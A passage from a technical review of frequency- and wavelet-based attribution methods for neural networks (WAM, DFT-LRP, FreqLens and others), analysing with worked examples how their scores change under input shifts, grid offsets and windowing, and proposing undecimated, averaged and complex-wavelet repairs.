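Such close agreement is surprising given the paper's definition of the measures. Insertion adds wavelet coefficients one group after another. All wavelets give the same image when every coefficient is zero and when every coefficient is present. In between, a partial set of Haar coefficients produces a blocky image, and a partial set of Daubechies coefficients produces a smoother one. For the scores to agree this closely, the network would have to assign these different images almost exactly the same probabilities on average. Even rounding errors could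 cause a difference in the eighth decimal, because neural networks usually calculate with about seven significant digits.

One possible reason is that the evaluation used the same wavelet in all three runs, but the published numbers are not enough to confirm or rule this out. For sound, the scores differ slightly, which Kasmi and colleagues attribute to small differences in how the wavelets reconstruct the signal. They argue that wavelets with identical reconstructions give identical explanations. But wavelets that reconstruct a signal identically from all their coefficients may still reconstruct it differently from only some of them. The paper itself illustrates that Haar emphasises edges and Daubechies texture.

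Even if the scores are correct, they cannot show that the individual explanations agree, because they are averages over many images and different rankings can have the same average.

Kasmi and colleagues also make the more specific claim that the importance of a given scale at a given location is the same for every mother wavelet. The step signal is a counterexample to the general idea that exact reconstruction fixes the importance of a scale. Moving the Haar grid by one sample gives another orthonormal wavelet basis that also reconstructs every signal exactly, but one basis assigns 0% of the step's output to fine detail and the other assigns 25%.

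### Randomised weights

An explanation should change when untrained weights replace the network's learned ones. Kasmi and colleagues tested WAM for this by resetting the layers of a ResNet-18, a small image classifier, one after another. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they measured the rank correlation between the original WAM scores and the scores after each reset. The correlation fell substantially as they reset more layers, so WAM responds to what the network has learned.

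The grid cannot have caused this drop. The image stayed in the same place throughout, so every comparison used the same coefficients at the same offset.

The correlation fell less for the path-integrated version than for the noise-averaged one. Kasmi and colleagues suggest this is because even random networks favour low frequencies. A simpler reason may also contribute. In the formula, path integration multiplies the gradient by the image's wavelet coefficients, which do not depend on the network's weights.

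The experiment has no baseline for judging the size of the drop in correlation. If shifting the image by one pixel reduced the correlation nearly as much as resetting a layer, the drop from resetting would be much less impressive. Adding the shifted image to the same plot would show whether it does.

### Scale shares of standard and adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand small image changes designed to mislead it. Earlier research had found that networks trained this way rely more on low frequencies. To check this with WAM, Kasmi and colleagues compared a standard ResNet with three adversarially trained ones. They computed 1,000 path-integrated explanations from ImageNet, normalised the importance of the scales for each image and averaged the results. As expected, the standard network relied more on fine scales than the adversarially trained ones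 did. WCAM had given a similar result for its own set of standard and robust models.

Averaging makes this result much less sensitive to the grid offset. Suppose the offset moves the fine share of each image up or down by 12.5 points, as it does for the step signal. If the offsets are random and independent, the error in an average over 1,000 images is only about 0.4 points.

Averaging over images does not remove effects that are the same in every image. A ResNet also discards outputs at regular intervals, and its grid has the same alignment with the wavelet grid for every image. If the network's gradient has a repeating pattern tied to its grid, the pattern will affect the same wavelet coefficients each time. Standard and adversarially trained networks could differ in the strength of such a pattern. The agreement with the earlier research, which used Fourier methods, makes it unlikely that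 such a pattern explains the whole result. Repeating the comparison with the wavelet grid shifted relative to the network would test this directly.

### Single explanations

The error in a single explanation isn't reduced by averaging over many images. For one image, an error of 12.5 points in the fine share could be larger than the difference between a robust and a fragile prediction. This matters because *Application cases of the Wavelet Attribution Method* suggests that scale shares can be used to assess the robustness of an individual prediction "on-the-fly".

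In the paper's aerial photography example, a classifier recognises a rooftop solar panel in one image but not in another image of the same panel. The WAM scores suggest that the network relied on noise at the finest scale of the first image, which is absent from the cleaner second image. When a pixel covers 20 centimetres of ground, the finest scale corresponds to details of 20 to 40 centimetres. This explanation may well be right, because the network's output did change and the second image contains less noise. But unless the panel has the same grid offset in both images, some of the difference in the fine-scale scores may come from the transform.

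No published experiment appears to have tested WAM on shifted inputs. Kasmi and colleagues cite the study in which Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed equivariance as a test of explanations, but only to justify comparing WAM with gradient-based methods.

Such a test would need little more than WAM already computes. After shifting the image by one pixel, a researcher could compute the new pixel gradient, move it back by one pixel and apply the wavelet transform. Any difference from the original coefficient gradient would come from the network or the boundary. Applying the transform without moving the gradient back gives the scores that WAM would report for the shifted image. The difference between the two transformed gradients would come from the wavelet grid.

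## Undecimated, averaged and complex wavelets as replacements

The standard wavelet transform depends on the grid offset because it discards every second filter output. Signal processing has three established fixes: keeping all the outputs, averaging the results over all positions of the grid, or running two parallel decimated transforms whose errors largely cancel. All three change only the transform, not the network.

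### Keeping every filter output

The undecimated transform applies the usual filters but keeps the output at every position. Instead of thinning the averages between rounds, it puts zeros between the filter's values, so each round still covers a wider stretch of the signal than the last. Ruipérez-Campillo, Laguna and colleagues (2026) use this transform in *Cyclostationary Phase Conditioning for Medical Time Series Diffusion* to restore noisy heart, muscle and brain recordings. They chose it because any circular shift of the signal moves every band by the same number of samples. This meets the condition WT = PW, where P moves each band by one place.

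*WNet* (Salama, Youssef and Diab, 2026) measured the difference on random sequences of 256 tokens, the word pieces a language model processes. With three decimated levels, a shift of one token changed the coefficients by 110% of their norm for Haar and by 67% for a long Daubechies wavelet. Two unrelated random sequences of equal norm would differ by about 141%, so the shifted Haar coefficients had little in common with the originals. The undecimated bands shifted with the input to within one part in a million. The paper did not compute attributions, but in a model such as half the sum of squared inputs, the gradient equals the input, so the same figures apply to the coefficient gradients.

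To score undecimated coefficients, the filters need rescaling. Keeping every output doubles the sum of squares in each round, and dividing each filter by √2 undoes this. With that scaling WᵀW is the identity, so Wᵀ turns the coefficients back into the signal, and the coefficient gradient is W∇f(x), just as for an orthonormal transform. One round of Haar then computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2 for every pair of neighbours, including the last and the first. For the step signal, with half the sum of squares as the model and a zero baseline, the scores are again z²/2:

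| | Original step | Shifted by one sample |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Averages | 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½ | ½, 0, 0, 0, ½, 1, 1, 1 |
| Details | 0, 0, 0, −½, 0, 0, 0, ½ | ½, 0, 0, 0, −½, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scores of the averages | 0, 0, 0, ⅛, ½, ½, ½, ⅛ | ⅛, 0, 0, 0, ⅛, ½, ½, ½ |
| Scores of the details | 0, 0, 0, ⅛, 0, 0, 0, ⅛ | ⅛, 0, 0, 0, ⅛, 0, 0, 0 |
| Fine-scale share | 12.5% | 12.5% |

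Every score moves one place to the right, and the total is 2 in both columns. This still requires the pixel gradient to shift with the input.

### Averaging over grid offsets

In 1995, Coifman and Donoho proposed another repair called cycle spinning. They shift the signal, remove the noise, shift the result back, and average over all the shifts. For attributions, the equivalent is computing the decimated scores at every grid offset and averaging them. One round of Haar has two offsets, which give the step signal fine-scale shares of 0% and 25%. Their average is 12.5%, the same as the undecimated result.

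The agreement is exact because the undecimated coefficients are the coefficients of both grids, each divided by √2. A score is a coefficient times a gradient, and both are scaled by 1/√2, so each score is half its decimated value. Summing the scores over both grids therefore gives the average. With J rounds there are 2ᴶ grids, and each coefficient at level j appears in a fraction 1/2ʲ of them, which is the weight the rescaled filters give it. On the step signal, three rounds assign 12.5% to the finest details, 18.75% to the middle ones, 18.75% to the coarsest detail and 50% to the overall average, wherever the step is. With the decimated transform, the middle and coarsest shares each ranged from 0% to 50%.

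Completeness makes the total the same at every offset. Without it, averaging the shares is different from averaging the scores and then computing a share. For the step, for example, WAM's absolute gradients gave fine-scale shares of 0% and 33%, which average to 16.7%, but the undecimated gradients give 20%. Both numbers are stable under shifts, but they are different quantities, so a paper that reports one should specify which.

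Siebert instead averages the part of the signal that each scale contributes to the reconstruction. Averaging this part over all circular shifts is the same as applying one fixed filter. For the finest Haar scale, the filter is (−¼, ½, −¼), which turns the original step into (−¼, 0, 0, −¼, ¼, 0, 0, ¼). Multiplying this result by the average gradient, which is half the input, leaves scores of ⅛ at samples 5 and 8, which add up to ¼, or 12.5% of the output.

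A practical advantage of this version is that the scores for one sample add up across scales to its ordinary integrated-gradients score, because Siebert's bands add up to the signal. At sample 5, the fine scale contributes ⅛ and the average ⅜, for a total of ½. A user would get one full-resolution heatmap per scale, and these would sum to the ordinary pixel heatmap.

Averaging over offsets may also help when the input stretches slightly instead of moving as a whole. *Random Dyadic Shift Scattering* (Chung, 2026) proves that, for operators that rearrange wavelet coefficients on a grid, averaging over grid positions removes all error from the translation part of a deformation. If ε is the largest local rate of stretching, the remaining error is at most proportional to ε for a fixed number of scales. On a single Haar grid, the error is of order √ε, which is much larger when ε is small. These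 results are about signal features, not attributions, and the constants are so large that the comparison is mainly useful when ε is very small.

These methods shift the wavelet grid and leave the input in place. *DAVE* (2026), a method for vision transformers, instead averages over transformed inputs, which requires running the model again.

### Complex wavelets

Nick Kingsbury proposed the dual-tree complex wavelet transform as a compromise that needs less computation. It runs two decimated transforms in parallel. The second wavelet is a copy of the first with the phase of every frequency component shifted by a quarter of a cycle, the same shift that separates a sine from a cosine. Each pair of coefficients, a and b, forms one complex number c = (a − ib)/2. *On the Shiftability of Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transforms* (Chaudhury and Unser, 2009) shows that the magnitude of c measures how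 strongly the signal matches the wavelet, while its phase encodes the signal's displacement. A small shift therefore mostly changes the phase, much as it does for a Fourier coefficient.

The rotation cancels in an attribution. Let c be a complex coefficient of the input and γ the corresponding coefficient of the average pixel gradient. If both transforms are orthonormal, the integrated-gradients score of the pair is

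2 Re(c γ̄)

where γ̄ is the complex conjugate of γ. For an invariant model with a zero baseline, the average gradient shifts with the input, so c and γ rotate by nearly the same angle and their product c γ̄ hardly changes. This only works if a and b share one score. Scored separately, they would exchange credit as the phase turned. With half the sum of squares as the model, the score of the pair is |c|², so a quarter turn can move all of it from a to b.

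How nearly constant is the magnitude? Barri, Dooms and Schelkens (2012), in *The Near Shift-Invariance of the Dual-Tree Complex Wavelet Transform Revisited*, answer this for wavelets that consist of a cosine of frequency ω₀ inside a smooth window w. Let u be the size of the shift as a fraction of the spacing between coefficients at the scale in question. The phase should rotate by ω₀u. They show that for small shifts, the error left after undoing this rotation is negligible compared with the change in a or b. They also give an explicit bound:

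error ≤ |c| · u · ℓ(q − p)

Here ℓ is the steepest slope of the window, and q − p is the length of the interval on which the window differs from its shifted copy.

That bound can't hold for every coefficient, because a coefficient c that is zero before the shift would have to stay zero afterwards, and it is easy to construct a signal for which it doesn't. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a safer bound, ½ u ‖x‖ ‖w′‖, where w′ is the slope of the window. It limits the error relative to the size of the whole signal, so large coefficients are stable in relative terms but small ones may not be. Barri and colleagues observe the same pattern in their numbers.

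They shifted a 512-sample block function by one sample. After they undid the rotation, the error was much smaller than the change in either real transform, and close to the minimum that any rotation could achieve. But a one-sample shift is small only at coarse scales. With their wavelet, it turns the phase by about 5° where the coefficients are 64 samples apart, and by about 152° at the finest scale, where they are two samples apart. The theory is therefore weakest for the fine-scale share. Usual implementations avoid this problem by keeping, in the second transform, the first-level outputs that the first transform discards, which makes the finest band undecimated.

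### No extra model passes for gradients

These repairs cost almost nothing for gradient methods, because the expensive part does not depend on the transform. On the straight path from a zero baseline, the coefficients at stage α are αWx, and the inverse transform turns them into αx. The network therefore receives the same inputs whichever wavelets the researcher chooses. It is enough to compute the average pixel gradient ḡ once. The scores are then

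(Wx)ᵢ (Wḡ)ᵢ

for any transform with WᵀW equal to the identity. Plain gradients are even simpler, since they only require W∇f(x). The noise-averaged version of WAM works too, because it adds the noise to the pixels and the transform of an average is the average of the transforms. With five levels, an image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 grid offsets, and a researcher could average over all of them without running the network again.

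Methods based on masks have no such shortcut, because each new mask produces a new image for the network to classify. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) reports that WAM needs one forward and backward pass, while CartoonX needs one for each optimisation step. At 2,000 steps, averaging CartoonX over 1,024 offsets would take about two million passes. WCAM, which uses 6,288 classifications per explanation, would need 6.4 million classifications. Optimising a single mask on undecimated coefficients would avoid the repetition, but the mask would be much larger.

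The number of coefficients per input value, with five levels, is:

| Transform | Recording | Image | Three-dimensional scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimated | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undecimated | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| Dual-tree | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An undecimated transform of an image keeps three full-size detail bands per level and one full-size band of averages, so five levels produce 16 coefficients per pixel. The dual-tree complex transform produces 2^d real coefficients per input value for d-dimensional input, or four per pixel for an image, at any number of levels. For one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image, the totals are 802,816 undecimated coefficients and 200,704 real dual-tree coefficients.

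Barri and colleagues consider the undecimated transform too computationally intensive for many uses. That may be less true on current hardware. In the language model of Salama and colleagues, training steps on sequences of 4,096 tokens were 22% to 38% faster with undecimated bands than with a decimated transform followed by its inverse. Each undecimated band takes one convolution and needs no reconstruction. For attributions, memory is probably the bigger concern, especially with three-dimensional scans.

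### Completeness and the choice of inverse

The main drawback of redundancy is conceptual. *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations* (2021) uses a method called TRIM, which explains a model through the inverse of a transform and requires that transform to be bijective, meaning that signals and coefficients correspond one to one. A redundant transform is not bijective because it has more coefficients than samples, so many different sets of coefficients produce the same signal, and many different inverses recover the signal from its coefficients.

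Completeness survives this. Let V be any linear inverse, so that VWx = x for every signal. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is Vᵀ∇f, and with a zero baseline the scores add up to

Σᵢ (Wx)ᵢ (Vᵀḡ)ᵢ = ⟨VWx, ḡ⟩ = ⟨x, ḡ⟩ = f(x) − f(0)

A tight frame is a redundant transform W for which WᵀW = A·I, where A is a constant and I is the identity. Its simplest inverse is V = Wᵀ/A, so its scores are complete.

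Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues give the constant A as J + 1 for J undecimated levels with orthogonal wavelets, but this is correct only for one level. With unscaled filters, each round doubles the sum of squares of a constant signal, so four rounds multiply it by 16. For the fastest alternation, +1, −1, +1, −1, the same four rounds only double the sum of squares. The transform is then not a tight frame, and no value of A makes Wᵀ/A recover the signal. Dividing every filter by √2 makes both factors 1. *Extreme Value Analysis of Empirical Frame Coefficients* (Haltmeier and Munk, 2012) describes the same growth more generally. If every wavelet has norm one, the upper limit on this factor increases without bound as signals get longer.

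Completeness doesn't determine the individual scores, though. An inverse that uses only one of the two grids of the step's undecimated coefficients recovers the signal perfectly, but the coefficients on the other grid get a gradient of zero, and the fine-scale share rises from 0% before the shift to 25% after it. So a redundant transform with a badly chosen inverse still has the original problem. The inverse Wᵀ/A avoids this because it treats both grids alike and shifts along with the signal. That is a good reason to prefer it, but it is still a choice, and each score depends on how the inverse divides credit among overlapping wavelets.

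### Deleting a redundant coefficient

Undecimated coefficients also can't vary independently. The Haar details of a circular signal are the differences between neighbours, which must add up to zero, so changing only one gives a set of coefficients that no signal can produce.

This complicates deletion tests. The original step has a detail of −½ at the jump between samples 4 and 5. Setting that detail to zero and applying Wᵀ changes the two samples from 0 and 1 to ¼ and ¾. When the new signal is transformed, the deleted detail returns at half its former size, because the neighbouring coefficients also describe the jump. The model's output falls by 3/16, but the coefficient's score was ⅛. With an orthonormal transform, the deleted coefficient would have stayed at zero, and for this model the drop would have equalled the score.

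Insertion and deletion results for decimated and undecimated transforms are therefore not directly comparable. Removing the top 1% of coefficients removes less distinct content when many of them are near copies of each other. Similarly, Haltmeier and Munk prove that for pure noise and smooth wavelets, the largest coefficient of a translation-invariant transform tends to be smaller than the largest among equally many coefficients from a less redundant frame. One way to avoid this problem is to delete a whole band, or all the coefficients around one location, instead of single coefficients. Even then, the drop in output may not equal the sum of the deleted coefficients' scores. For example, deleting all the fine details of the step lowers the output by 0.375, but their scores add up to 0.25.

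### Sparse codes on non-orthogonal dictionaries

Schnake and colleagues deal with non-uniqueness differently. Their method, DictXAI, describes the input with a dictionary of patterns, called atoms, which can overlap and can outnumber the samples. It chooses the coefficients αⱼ by minimising

½ ‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

where dⱼ are the atoms. The second term drives most coefficients to exactly zero, so the explanation involves only a few atoms. Whatever they fail to reproduce becomes one extra atom, which ensures that the network still receives the original input. DictXAI then attributes the output to the atoms with a standard method. Occlusion, for example, subtracts αⱼdⱼ from the input and measures the drop in the output.

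A sparse code shifts with the input if the dictionary contains every atom at every circular position and the minimum is unique, because the shifted code then fits the shifted signal equally well at the same penalty. Many dictionaries don't meet the first requirement. One dictionary in the paper places roughly 10,000 wave-like filters on a 5 × 5 grid of centres over a 28 × 28 image, so, as with decimated wavelets, shifting an atom by one pixel doesn't produce another atom in the dictionary.

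Schnake and colleagues prove a stability property for small changes in the input's values. Shifting a sharp edge by one sample is a large change in these terms, altering the step signal by 71% of its norm. WAM can therefore have input stability, as their comparison table lists, and still depend on the grid offset.

Their main comparison with wavelets used handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every training image of a 6 so that a network would learn to recognise it. Then they removed the components that overlapped most with the watermark and trained a new network on the cleaned images. With DictXAI, the new network came within 0.7 percentage points of one trained on clean data for all three watermarks they tried. With WAM and CartoonX on a decimated Daubechies basis, the new network did no better than the original for two of the three watermarks. Redundancy may have helped, but DictXAI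 had also learned its dictionary from the watermarked images, so some atoms could match the watermark closely. Running an undecimated version of WAM through the same test would show how much of the gap comes from redundancy alone.

### Repairs tried on attributions

DictXAI shows that attribution can work on a redundant representation, though its experiments did not test shifts. ShearletX probably counts as a test of an undecimated transform, but it optimises a mask and so needs more than a single gradient calculation. No published attribution method appears to use the dual-tree transform. The results above for undecimated WAM scores, scores averaged over grid offsets and complex coefficients come from derivations and small calculations, not experiments on trained networks.

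The closest experimental evidence comes from signal restoration. When Ruipérez-Campillo and colleagues removed the undecimated transform from their model, the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio on heart recordings fell from 16.0 to 15.5 decibels. On pulse recordings from the wrist, removing it slightly improved the results.

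## Fourier and spectrogram explanations of sound, brain and sensor signals

Wavelets need these repairs because their coefficients sit on a grid of positions, whereas a circular shift changes only the phases of Fourier coefficients. Researchers who explain networks for sound, heart and brain recordings often choose Fourier coefficients for interpretability rather than for this property, since a pitch or a heart rate means more to a listener or a doctor than a single sample does. Whether the attribution scores are stable under shifts depends on how the method handles phase and whether it cuts the recording into pieces.

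### An inverse transform in front of the network

*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2023) attaches two linear layers to the front of a trained network. The first computes the Fourier transform and the second inverts it, so an attribution method can score the frequency coefficients without retraining, as WAM scores wavelet coefficients.

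Their method, DFT-LRP, combines these layers with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output and works backwards, dividing the relevance of each neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The total stays the same from layer to layer. Suppose sample n has the value xₙ and the relevance Rₙ, and let gₙ = Rₙ/xₙ. For gradient times input, g is the gradient, and for integrated gradients with a zero baseline it is the average gradient. Carrying the relevance one layer further back gives frequency k the score

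Rₖ = (1/N) Re(X̄ₖ Gₖ)

where X̄ₖ is the complex conjugate of the signal's Fourier coefficient and Gₖ is the Fourier coefficient of g. Added up over all frequencies, these scores equal the total relevance of the samples.

Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, derive the same formula from integrated gradients. Their Cross-domain Integrated Gradients method works with any invertible, differentiable transform, including those with complex coefficients. They treat the real and imaginary parts of a coefficient as two ordinary inputs and add their scores, which preserves completeness. For the Fourier transform, they show that the method is equivalent to passing ordinary integrated gradients through the inspection layer.

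### How the phases cancel

By the shift theorem, a circular shift multiplies Xₖ by a phase factor. If the model is invariant to the shift, g shifts with the signal, so Gₖ is multiplied by the same factor. The conjugate X̄ₖ is multiplied by the inverse factor, so the two cancel and the score of every frequency stays exactly the same. With complex wavelets, the scores stay only approximately the same.

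For LRP, g is not a gradient, so the chain-rule proof that g shifts with the input doesn't apply. g still shifts with the input if every layer treats all positions alike, as in a network of circular convolutions without strides, followed by an average over all positions. However, a network could be invariant to shifts without being built that way.

The cancellation also requires adding the real and imaginary parts. The real part measures how much of a cosine the signal contains, and the imaginary part how much of a sine. Take one cycle of a cosine over eight samples, with half the sum of squares as the model and integrated gradients from zero. The output is 2 at every position:

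| Shift | Cosine part | Sine part | Sum | With the phase subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Shifting the signal by two samples, a quarter of a cycle, turns a cosine into a sine, so all the relevance moves from the cosine part to the sine part.

The last column shows the effect of a likely misprint. Vielhaben and colleagues give the two parts correctly, but their combined formula contains cos(2πkn/N − φₖ), where φₖ is the phase of the signal's coefficient. The two parts add up to an expression with + φₖ, as Kechris and colleagues print. With the minus sign, the phases add instead of cancelling, and the scores no longer sum to the output. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023), which applies DFT-LRP to sound recognition, repeats the minus sign in its spectrogram version.

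The software used in the original experiments was probably correct. On signals with random phases, DFT-LRP scored the same as integrated gradients and gradient times input, both of which Vielhaben and colleagues computed by differentiating through the inverse transform. The wrong sign would have made the scores differ. Any implementation based on the printed formula is worth checking on a shifted cosine.

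### Experiments with frequency scores

That agreement comes from a test with a known answer, in which Vielhaben and colleagues trained a small network to detect which of four frequencies were present in a signal of 2,560 samples. The frequencies that defined the correct answer received 94% of the positive relevance with little noise and 80% with strong noise.

They then looked for networks that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. After they added low-frequency noise to every recording of a spoken "zero", a network learned to call almost any noisy recording a zero. The network's relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, a pattern that was much harder to see in the sample scores. In a heartbeat classifier, the most relevant "frequency" for 44% of the test recordings was k = 0, the mean of the signal, whereas a cardiologist would look at the shape of the beat.

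Kechris and colleagues explained a network that estimates heart rate from a light sensor on the wrist. The scores were highest at the heart rate and its double for an accurate estimate, but at frequencies unrelated to the heart for an estimate that was wrong by 27 beats per minute. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for deleting the top 3% of samples and 9 for deleting random frequencies.

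On spoken digits, their method has a faithfulness score of 0.19, compared with 0.252 for integrated gradients with an inspection layer (lower is better). But they had shown that the two methods are equivalent, and they took the 0.252 from an earlier benchmark, so the gap is more likely due to a different network or numerical setting than to a better method.

Neither paper reports a test on shifted signals. The closest result is a formula from Kechris and colleagues for a network with one convolution, a ReLU and an average over time. It gives a pure tone's frequency the score ab/π, where a is the tone's amplitude and b is the filter's gain at that frequency. The score doesn't depend on the tone's phase, as expected from the cancellation.

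However, their method doesn't guarantee stability with other transforms. They also tried Haar wavelets, which again divide the signal along a fixed grid. For brain recordings they used independent component analysis, which separates overlapping sources by combining the electrodes' signals at each instant. If the combination is fixed, shifting the recording in time shifts every component equally, so each component keeps its total score when the model is invariant to the shift.

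### Windows that cut the signal

Recordings rarely wrap around, though this doesn't always matter. Vielhaben and colleagues pad their spoken digits with zeros, so moving a word within the zeros is the same as a circular shift. But most monitoring devices cut a window from a continuous recording, usually in the middle of a cycle.

Consider a cosine that completes one and a half cycles in eight samples. No Fourier frequency matches it, so its power leaks into several. Moving the wave one sample later in the window brings in a new sample with the value 0.38 and pushes out one with the value −0.38. Half the sum of squares is 2 both times, but the relevance moves:

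| Cycles per window | Share, original | Share, one sample later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the mean) | 3% | 10% |
| 1 | 36% | 61% |
| 2 | 49% | 28% |
| 3 | 9% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 0% |

The most relevant frequency changes from two cycles to one, although the wave and the output stay the same. The boundary causes this change, because the second window is not a circular shift of the first.

A single tone still leaks into other frequencies when the window holds many of its cycles, but the leakage hardly depends on the tone's phase. Phase matters most for slow waves in short windows. For example, a 1 Hz wave completes one and a half cycles in the heartbeat classifier's 1.5-second recordings.

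### Spectrogram frames

A spectrogram divides a recording into short frames and computes a Fourier transform of each, so it shows when each frequency occurs. Successive frames start a fixed number of samples apart, called the hop. DFT-LRP has a spectrogram version that scores each frequency in each frame.

The hop sets a sampling grid, like the one in a decimated wavelet transform. Suppose a system takes 16,000 samples per second and uses a hop of 160 samples, so a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds. Delaying the signal by 10 milliseconds moves the contents of each frame into the next. A delay of 5 milliseconds is only half a hop, so no frame of the delayed signal has the same contents as any frame of the original.

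Suppose the frames are also 160 samples long and a 1,000 Hz tone fills exactly one of them. If the model is half the sum of squares, all the relevance in that frame goes to 1,000 Hz. Delaying the tone by 5 milliseconds puts half of it in each of two frames. Its coefficient in each frame is then half as large, so its score there is a quarter of the original. Across both frames, 1,000 Hz gets only 50% of the relevance, and the other 50% goes to frequencies that the tone does not contain.

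In their evaluation on spoken digits, Vielhaben and colleagues used 100-millisecond frames of this kind, with sharp edges and no overlap. The relevance of each frame therefore equals the total relevance of its samples, which overlapping frames don't allow. These frames also make the scores sensitive to where a word starts. The researchers suspected that the sharp edges had made their heatmaps more complex, but did not move the frames to check.

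Overlapping frames with smooth edges would reduce the effect. A hop of one sample would remove it, except at the ends of the recording. Averaging the scores over all 160 frame positions would also remove it and, as with wavelets, needs no further runs of the network. But if the network takes a spectrogram as input, the frames are part of the model, and a short delay can change the network's output as well as the scores.

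### EEG-Xplain

In *EEG-Xplain*, Ma and Wang (2026) explain large networks pre-trained on EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They divide the signal into five standard bands, from delta (0.5–4 Hz) to gamma (30–45 Hz). For each electrode and band, they filter out the band and use the filtered recording as the baseline for integrated gradients.

By completeness, the resulting score is f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the filtered recording. This is the drop in the output when the filter removes the band from that electrode. Running the network once on x and once on x′ would give the same number without gradients.

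The score is also stable under circular shifts if the network is invariant to them. Filtering a shifted recording gives the same result as shifting the filtered one, so the baseline moves with the signal, whereas a fixed baseline can become misaligned with a heartbeat. In practice, the edges of the recording are again a problem, because a filter that separates frequencies 1 Hz apart needs about a second of signal, and part of that is missing near both ends. The networks also divide the recording into fixed segments, so their outputs may change with the starting point. The band scores would then change because the network's output had changed.

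In their results, Ma and Wang instead describe the band scores as integrated gradients applied to the power in each band. Power does not depend on phase, so this version should also be stable, but it would generally give different scores.

Ma and Wang report frequency band scores for one network that distinguishes people with depression from healthy controls in a dataset of 64 people. The waves that counted most clearly towards the correct answer were alpha waves (8–13 Hz) at the back of the head for controls and slow waves at the front and sides for patients. Both patterns fit earlier findings about depression. Ma and Wang suspect that some of the relevance assigned to the gamma band comes from muscle activity.

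They checked the scores of electrodes and time segments by masking them and comparing the score ranking with the resulting drop in the output. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation for electrodes reached 0.98. They did not run this check on the bands or report any test with shifted recordings.

### Fixed phases in FreqLens

*FreqLens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds the explanation into a forecasting network. Its input is a window of 96 past measurements, such as hourly traffic. The network compares them with 32 waves of the form cos(2πft + φ) and selects eight. Here t counts from the start of the window, and training determines both f and φ. A small separate network turns each selected wave's coefficients into a contribution to the forecast, and these contributions are the attributions. A residual path supplies the rest of the forecast directly from the measurements.

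The fixed phase makes the coefficients depend on where the window starts. For a daily cycle with phase α, measured hourly, the coefficient of a 24-hour wave with phase φ is proportional to cos(α − φ). The coefficient is at its maximum when the two phases match, and it drops to zero if the window starts six hours later. Because the small networks have no constant terms, they output zero when the coefficient is zero, so the daily cycle is assigned no contribution even though it is as strong as before.

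A forecast should change when its window moves, because a later window covers later hours. The daily contribution should keep its size and move with the clock. A single fixed-phase coefficient can't produce this shift. If all the measurements peak at the same hour, the small network can only produce stronger or weaker copies of two fixed curves, one for positive coefficients and one for negative ones.

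Other parts of the model can partly compensate. Traffic sensors peak at different hours, so their coefficients need not all vanish together. Two waves of nearly equal frequency can also act as a cosine and a sine, but credit would then shift from one to the other as the window moves. Chen and colleagues discourage this solution by penalising frequencies that are close together. It would be safer to give each frequency both a cosine and a sine and score the pair jointly.

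Chen and colleagues repeat the training with five random seeds in their main experiments but do not compare windows with different starting points. All five runs on the traffic data ended with periods near 24 and 12 hours, which they present as a discovery. However, training starts from 32 periods spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between 2 and 96 hours. Neighbouring periods differ by only 13%, so before training begins, one already lies within 7% of any daily or half-daily cycle, close enough to meet the 15% threshold they use for a match. On weather data, every run found a "weekly" cycle of exactly 160 hours, the longest period the model allows.

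It is also unclear how much the waves contribute. On the weather data, removing the top eight frequencies changed the forecasts by about three millionths of a standard deviation. By the model's definition, removing a frequency should change the forecast in proportion to its attribution, so either the attributions were tiny or the test did not remove what it was meant to. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the changes are smaller than expected and point to their proof. Removing the residual path raised the error on the traffic data from 0.27 to 3.14, while always predicting the average would give about 1. Anyone running a shift test would therefore first need to confirm that the frequency contributions are large enough to matter.

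### Frequency scores without location

If the scores for a whole signal are the same wherever an event occurs, they cannot be used to find where it occurred. For example, if the model is half the sum of squares and the input is an eight-sample signal with a single click, each of the eight Fourier coefficients gets a score of 1/16, whichever sample contains the click. Scores for the individual samples would identify its position.

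This limits the methods to questions in which timing doesn't matter. FLEXtime, for example, learns which frequency bands a network needs. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) points out that FLEXtime assumes a stationary signal, one whose frequency content stays the same over time, and so selects bands only along the frequency axis. It can identify an alarm's pitch, for instance, but not when the alarm sounded.

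Spectrogram explanations recover the timing that Fourier explanations lose, but they are less precise about frequency. In the four-frequency test by Vielhaben and colleagues, the share of positive relevance on the correct frequencies fell from 94% for the whole signal to 80% with windows half the signal's length, and to 36% with windows a tenth of its length. The signals were stationary, so the shorter windows reduced frequency precision without adding useful information about timing.

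Location matters less when the evidence extends over the whole input. Schnake and colleagues cite work by Kauffmann and colleagues, who used Fourier explanations on networks that detect anomalies in images. The explanations showed that the networks were sensitive to antialiasing, the smoothing that prevents false patterns when software shrinks an image. Its trace is spread across the image, so a pixel heatmap has no particular place to highlight. The same cancellation of phases applies in two dimensions if the shift happens after software shrinks the image. If the scene moves before software shrinks the image without antialiasing, the false patterns move differently from the scene. The new image is then not a shifted copy of the old one, and its frequency scores can change.

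## Constant offsets and misaligned baselines

Even when an attribution method scores raw pixels or samples, without a wavelet grid or spectrogram frames, its scores can change while the network's output stays the same. This often happens because the input shifts relative to the baseline, either in value, as when software stores black as −1 instead of 0, or in time, as when a recording starts at a different point in the heartbeat.

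### Two networks with different biases

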